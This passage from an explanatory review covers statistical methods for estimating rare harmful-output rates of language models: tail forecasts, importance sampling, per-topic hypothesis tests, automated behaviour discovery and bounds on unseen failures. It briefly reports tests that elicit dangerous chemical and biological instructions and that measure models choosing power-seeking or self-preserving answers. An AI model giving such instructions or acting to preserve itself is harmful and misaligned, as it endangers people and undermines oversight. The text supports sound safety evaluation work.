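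They convert each prompt risk p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. A theorem about the largest values in random samples suggests that, for many distributions, these points should lie close to a straight line. They extend the line to estimate the risk level that only one prompt in n exceeds, where n is much larger than the number of prompts in the test.

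On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. If one prompt in 100 has a risk above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a risk above 0.1%, −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor for each further tenfold increase in n gives risk levels of about 0.6% for one prompt in 10,000, 2% for one in 100,000 and 5% for one in a million.

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit instructions. To avoid sampling millions of responses, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the tested model would give one specific harmful answer, using the probabilities it assigns to each piece of text. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000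 other queries.

| Forecast of the highest risk | Fitted tail | Normal curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, as a power of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Same error as a factor | About 50 | About 250 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The fitted tail's forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and some of the other forecasts must have been off by far more. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 in tests with 100 queries to about 20 in tests with 1,000. Because the probabilities were tiny, even large factors amounted to less than 2 percentage points on average.

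Two smaller experiments used outcomes closer to real failures. In one, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and checked each response for a key ingredient or step. The average error was a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that no risk would exceed the highest in the test. In the other, they measured how often different system prompts led a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points overall and 14 on questions where no system prompt in the test had made that answer the more likely one.

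These results are good enough to warn a developer that a rare failure is likely, but the forecasts are not upper confidence bounds. Jones and colleagues give no margin of error and list adding one as future work. The fit also depends on only ten points, and the largest extrapolation they tested was just under a factor of a thousand, much less than a service with billions of queries would need.

### Measuring small risks cheaply

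The forecast requires a risk for each prompt, and measuring a small risk by sampling takes many responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 responses to each of the 313 StrongREJECT prompts. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the prompts when it always chose the most likely next token, but 74% of the prompts drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random responses. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27%. These results don't refute a claim that 99% of prompts have a risk below 1%, because a prompt with a risk of 0.01% has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 responses.

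Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of responses needed. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful response by the probability that the original model would produce it, divided by the probability that the altered model would. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 could be enough to estimate a risk of around 0.01%. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outside evaluators usually can't use it on commercial models.

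Jones and colleagues used the estimates to forecast risk on unseen queries, with some success. They also found that harmless rewording could change a prompt's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to how the model handles the request in general. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another estimator for individual prompts and suggests using the estimator's results in Jones and colleagues' forecast.

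### Kinds of prompt that the test missed

The forecast's main weakness, which better measurements don't fix, is that the riskiest prompts in use may be of a kind the test did not include. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a type of prompt that occurs once in a hundred million. Ten billion queries in use would contain about a hundred of these prompts, but a test of a million would probably contain none, so the line would describe only the other prompts.

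The forecast's error has several causes. Chance variation in the top ten scores makes forecasts slightly too high on average, which fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% were too low. A curved tail can raise or lower the forecast. Leaving a rare, risky kind of prompt out of the test lowers it, possibly by a great deal.

Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts from WildChat that carried a toxicity label and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all 11 models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, 250 prompts were used to forecast the highest risk among 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

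Their remedy is to train the model so that its risks become easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of training prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the highest risks. The training prompts probably need to include the rare kind of prompt, so the method is unlikely to help with a kind that nobody has thought of.

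The running example would have the same problem if the evaluator's 100 topics happened not to include a failing one. A line fitted to the highest risks among the other prompts would give no evidence of a topic with a risk of 96%.

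## Claims about every topic, and the search for failing ones

None of the claims so far rules out a model that fails nearly every time on one small topic. A developer who wants to rule that out can make the stronger claim that no topic on a stated list has a failure rate of 1% or more. One failing topic makes this claim false, so the evaluator has to test each topic separately.

### Testing every topic at once

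The null hypothesis is that at least one topic on the list has a failure rate of 1% or more. In an intersection-union test, the evaluator tests each topic at the 5% level and makes the claim only if every topic passes. In the report *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, Berger (1980) proposed this test for buyers of manufactured goods. Berger's example is upholstery fabric, which a buyer should accept only if it meets all nine standards for strength, shrinkage, colour and flammability.

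An evaluator can claim that every topic's failure rate is below 1% without making each topic's test stricter, even though running many tests usually requires this. If the claim is false, at least one topic has a failure rate of 1% or more. The evaluator can make the claim only if that topic passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time, however strongly the topics' results are correlated. A false claim is hardest to detect when one topic fails exactly 1% of the time and the others never fail.

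For the same reason, the largest of the topics' 95% upper confidence bounds is a valid 95% upper bound on the worst topic's failure rate.

The usual correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 100 topics, each topic would need 757 clean prompts instead of 299. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026), a proposal for regulating AI systems according to their use, applies this correction to guarantees for many subgroups. The correction is unnecessary for an all-or-nothing claim, but an evaluator who certifies only the topics that pass needs it. Without it, if all 100 topics had a failure rate of exactly 1%, about five would pass by luck and be wrongly certified.

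deVadoss also points out that guarantees for small groups are expensive when the evaluator samples prompts in proportion to use. A topic that makes up 0.1% of use would need a random sample of about 299,000 prompts to yield 299 on that topic. Writing or collecting prompts for each topic directly avoids this cost, although they still have to be representative of the topic.

### The cost of passing

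With a threshold of 1%, each topic needs 299 independent prompts with no failures, or 29,900 prompts for 100 topics. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% on every topic, a tenth of the threshold, would pass each topic 74% of the time, but its chance of passing all 100 would be about one in 10^13.

A usable test has to allow some failures, which means collecting more prompts to keep each topic's test at the 5% level. The table assumes one response per prompt and a true failure rate of 0.1% on every topic:

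| Failures allowed per topic | Prompts per topic | Prompts for 100 topics | Chance that one topic passes | Chance that all 100 pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 29,900 | 74.1% | 1 in 10^13 |
| 1 | 473 | 47,300 | 91.8% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 628 | 62,800 | 97.4% | 7% |
| 3 | 773 | 77,300 | 99.2% | 45% |
| 4 | 913 | 91,300 | 99.8% | 78% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 104,900 | 99.9% | 93% |

The evaluator has to choose a row before seeing any results. Allowing five failures per topic takes three and a half times as many prompts as allowing none, but it turns an almost impossible test into one that a good model usually passes.

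A different way of combining the results would probably not help much. Berger shows that, under fairly restrictive conditions, no other test in a reasonable class gives a good product a better chance of passing. (The class consists of tests in which better results never turn a pass into a fail.)

In the running example, the failing topic rules out the claim at any threshold below about 99%. Suppose the developer fixes the model and a new evaluation, again with 5,000 responses, finds no failures. If the 50 responses on each topic were independent, the evaluator could claim that no topic has a failure rate above 5.8%. But the responses come from only ten prompts per topic, and counting prompts instead of responses raises the bound to 26%.

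### Naming the topics that fail

A developer who wants to fix a model needs to know which topics fail. The evaluator therefore tests, for each topic, the null hypothesis that the failure rate is 1% or less, and flags the topic if the test rejects it. A false flag wastes some of the developer's time, while a false certificate can put an unsafe model into use. For this reason, *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), which is about finding groups of people whom a model serves badly, accepts weaker error control for flags than for certificates.

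The evaluator still needs some control over false flags. Suppose 100 topics all had a failure rate at the threshold, and each independent test had a 5% chance of a false flag. The evaluator would expect five false flags and would get at least one 99.4% of the time. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no flags.

The standard way to control it is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses to flag groups:

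1. For each of the m topics, calculate a p-value, the chance of seeing at least as many failures if the topic's failure rate were exactly at the threshold.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/m times the target rate, and flag the first k topics.

With 100 topics and a target of 10%, flagging a single topic requires a p-value of 0.1% or less, while flagging five requires each to have a p-value of 0.5% or less. If the evaluator takes one response to each of ten prompts per topic, a topic needs three failures to be flagged on its own, but two are enough when at least five topics have two failures each.

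In the running example, the evaluator could pick one response at random from each prompt. Nearly all ten responses on the failing topic would be failures, so its p-value would be far below one in a billion. On each of the two topics with a single failure, the evaluator has a one in five chance of picking that failure, which would give a p-value of 9.6%. An uncorrected test at the 10% level would then flag that topic too, but the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would flag only the failing one.

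The procedure allows more false flags when more topics fail. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that if no group exceeds the limit, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of any flag at all. With a 10% target, a model with no failing topics therefore has at most a 10% chance of being flagged. If many topics fail and the evaluator flags 40, about four of those flags could be false.

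An unflagged topic may still be unsafe, since a topic with a 10% failure rate has a 35% chance of producing no failures in ten independent prompts.

### Why the worst topic needs fresh prompts

The topic with the highest observed failure rate usually looks worse than it is, because its rate is the highest partly by chance. Suppose that all 100 topics have a failure rate of 1% and the evaluator collects 50 independent responses on each. There is a 75% chance that at least one topic has three or more failures, an observed rate of at least 6%. A new test of that topic would give a rate of 1% on average.

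A hierarchical model can correct for some of this by shrinking extreme rates, but the correction is only as good as the fit of its assumed distribution. It is simpler to use the first set of results to choose the suspicious topic, then estimate its failure rate only from new prompts.

Luck can't explain 48 failures in 50 responses, so selection hardly affects the result for the failing topic in the running example. Fresh prompts would still be important if the evaluator had defined the topic after reading the failures. An evaluator who notices that several failing prompts mention a laboratory might describe the topic as "questions about laboratories". Because the evaluator based that description on the failing prompts, only new questions about laboratories can show whether the model usually fails on them.

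The developer also needs new prompts after a repair. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, a study of conventional software, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) note that there is no reason to think a set of tests has any further significance once programmers have fixed the faults it exposed. A language model might learn to refuse the exact prompts from the first test while still failing on similar ones.

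### Automated discovery of behaviours

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) combines a search for patterns with tests on fresh prompts. It defines a behaviour as a predictable relationship between inputs and outputs, as distinct from a single striking example. A language model, acting as the discovery agent, proposes hypotheses about a target model in ordinary language, such as "the model writes longer recipes for this dish in French than in English", and writes prompts to test them.

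The agent may return to the same hypothesis several times, so the method measures evidence with e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is never negative and has an average of at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against the null. One way to turn a p-value p into an e-value is

e = κ × p^(κ − 1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With κ = 1/2, a p-value of 1% becomes an e-value of 5, and two such results on separate batches of prompts multiply to 25. The product is still a valid e-value, whereas multiplying p-values does not give a valid p-value.

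eBH, the e-value version of Benjamini-Hochberg, accepts the k hypotheses with the largest e-values if each is at least K/(k × target rate), where K is the number of hypotheses. It works even when the hypotheses overlap, but the evaluator has to fix an upper limit on K in advance. A budget of 900 prompts in batches of 30 allows up to 30 hypotheses, so with a target of 10% a single discovery would need an e-value of 300. If the agent tested only ten hypotheses, an e-value of 100 would have been enough had the limit been set at ten.

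Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, uses the number of hypotheses actually tested:

1. The agent proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an earlier one.
2. It writes a fresh batch of prompts, and the target model responds to them.
3. A statistical test gives a p-value, which the method converts and multiplies into that hypothesis's running e-value.
4. Testing of a hypothesis stops when its e-value reaches 50 or after three batches. The agent also abandons hypotheses whose e-value falls below 0.99.
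5. When the budget runs out, eBH selects the discoveries, at a level adjusted for the stopping rules.

Using the actual number of hypotheses tested could bias the result if the agent chose that number after reading the responses. In the stricter of two versions, the agent therefore never sees the responses, and it sees only a broad range for each e-value when it chooses what to test next. The guarantee also has a small gap, because a false hypothesis may reach the limit of 50 by chance. Madras and colleagues put this probability at about 3% on average.

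They tried the method on two text tasks and three image tasks. The text tasks were about recipe length and the absence of hedging words, with Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini as targets. The discovery agents were Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the image tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash tested the image model Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, looking for patterns in the colours of cats, the hands people use, and the image model's success at completing mirror images.

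To check each discovery, the researchers ran 100 new prompts and counted it as replicated if the new p-value was 5% or less. These are averages per run, with a target false discovery rate of 10%:

| Method | Text: reported | Text: replicated | Text: estimated false discovery rate | Images: reported | Images: replicated | Images: estimated false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own judgement | 7.5 | 4.0 | 27% | 8.1 | 3.5 | 53% |
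| The same agent, with eBH | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2% | 2.7 | 2.4 | 10% |
| Separate test of each hypothesis | 8.4 | 7.9 | 1% | 6.1 | 5.9 | 1% |
| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | Below 1% | 7.1 | 6.9 | 1% |

The estimated rates use all the new p-values, so they differ from the share of discoveries that failed to replicate. The agent in the first two rows kept a log of every response and was one of the better methods that didn't use statistical tests. Across all tasks, methods without these tests had average false discovery rates of about 40% to 95%. A pattern of failure reported by an AI agent therefore needs an independent test.

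The table gives weaker support for DISCO's correction for multiple hypotheses. Separate tests, which do not control the false discovery rate, did about as well. One likely reason is that most of the hypotheses in these tasks were true, leaving few opportunities for false discoveries. In a simulation where true patterns were sparse, separate tests exceeded the target false discovery rate and DISCO did not. A search for failures in a model that rarely fails would probably resemble the simulation more closely.

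All five tasks were harmless, and Madras and colleagues warn that a discovery may not hold for prompts written differently. The mirror-image task comes closest to a search for failing topics. In one replicated finding, the image model completed snowflake patterns on a white background correctly less than 90% of the time. The batches would have to be larger to find rare failures.

### What a list of topics can hide

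A claim about every topic depends on how finely the list divides the prompts. If the list in the running example combined the failing topic with nine clean ones of equal size, the combined topic would have a failure rate of 9.6%. A developer who could redraw the list after seeing the results could hide almost any failing topic this way, so deVadoss requires evaluators to fix the groups in advance.

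Even if the list of topics is drawn up honestly, a topic that passes at a threshold of 1% can contain a narrower subject, making up just under 1% of its prompts, on which the model always fails. Dividing each of the 100 topics into ten would expose some of these subjects, but the zero-failure test would then need 299,000 prompts instead of 29,900.

Software engineers have debated a similar question for decades. A tester can divide a program's possible inputs into classes and try a few from each (partition testing), or draw inputs from the whole range (random testing). Hamlet and Taylor found surprisingly little difference in the two methods' chances of revealing at least one failure. In one model from earlier research, 32 random tests did as well as one test in each of 25 classes.

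In the running example, a list of topics helps when there are few prompts per topic. One prompt from each of the 100 topics would have a 96% chance of producing at least one failure, compared with 63% for 100 prompts drawn at random. This is close to the largest advantage Hamlet and Taylor found for classes of equal weight. With ten prompts per topic, or 1,000 drawn at random, either method would almost certainly find a failure.

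According to Hamlet and Taylor, partition testing gains its advantage only by testing more heavily where failures are likely. A list of suspected harms can therefore be very useful if those harms are rare in ordinary use, but dividing prompts into categories just for coverage adds little. They also argue that passing a few tests per class is no basis for confidence in a program. That criticism applies to ten prompts per topic, but much less to several hundred random prompts per topic, which do support a claim about every topic on the list.

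### Failures outside the list

Sampling from ordinary use can give some information about failures nobody thought to list. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper confidence bound on the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure not yet seen. This probability can only fall as testing continues, because each new kind of failure becomes a known one once it is seen.

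A simple version uses the rule of three. If an evaluator decides in advance to examine 300 random sessions and none contains a new kind of failure, the probability of a new kind in the next session is below 1% with 95% confidence. Li and colleagues' method lets the evaluator check the bound after every session and stop once it is low enough. The method works like a series of bets that the next session won't contain a new kind of failure. The bets lose money while new kinds are common and make money once they become rare, so large winnings are evidence that few remain.

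The researchers tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol described the failures, and they grouped the descriptions into 538 kinds. Bringing the bound below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. This result is modest because at most about a fifth of the sessions contained any failure. It also depends on the grouping, since broader categories would make new kinds rarer even if the agents didn't change.

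The bound doesn't cover failures the evaluator has already seen, so it is most useful if the developer fixes those or plans for them. It doesn't measure how severe the unseen kinds of failure might be. It also requires the evaluator to draw sessions at random from expected use, or with known probabilities that allow reweighting.

### When a search finds nothing

An adaptive search changes its prompts in response to the model's answers and can find failures that random sampling would almost never reach. However, its prompts aren't a random sample from any population, so if 10,000 attempts find no failures, the evaluator can't use the rule of three to bound the failure rate at 0.03%. The attempts may all have been variations on one unsuccessful idea.

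Kaur shows how such a result can still count as evidence. Let q_1 be the probability that the search finds a failure in an unsafe model, and q_0 the probability that it finds one in an acceptable model. A search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

(1 − q_1) / (1 − q_0).

If a search finds something in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one unsuccessful search divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence when comparing a failure rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05%. But if the search finds something in 90% of models whether they are safe or not, an unsuccessful search provides no evidence. Kaur chose these probabilities for illustration, and evaluators seldom know the real ones.

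An evaluator could estimate q_1 by training known failures into test models and counting how many the search finds. Finding 20 out of 20 would give 95% confidence that the search finds at least 86% of failures of that kind. Planted failures may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, so this figure could be too high for the model being evaluated.
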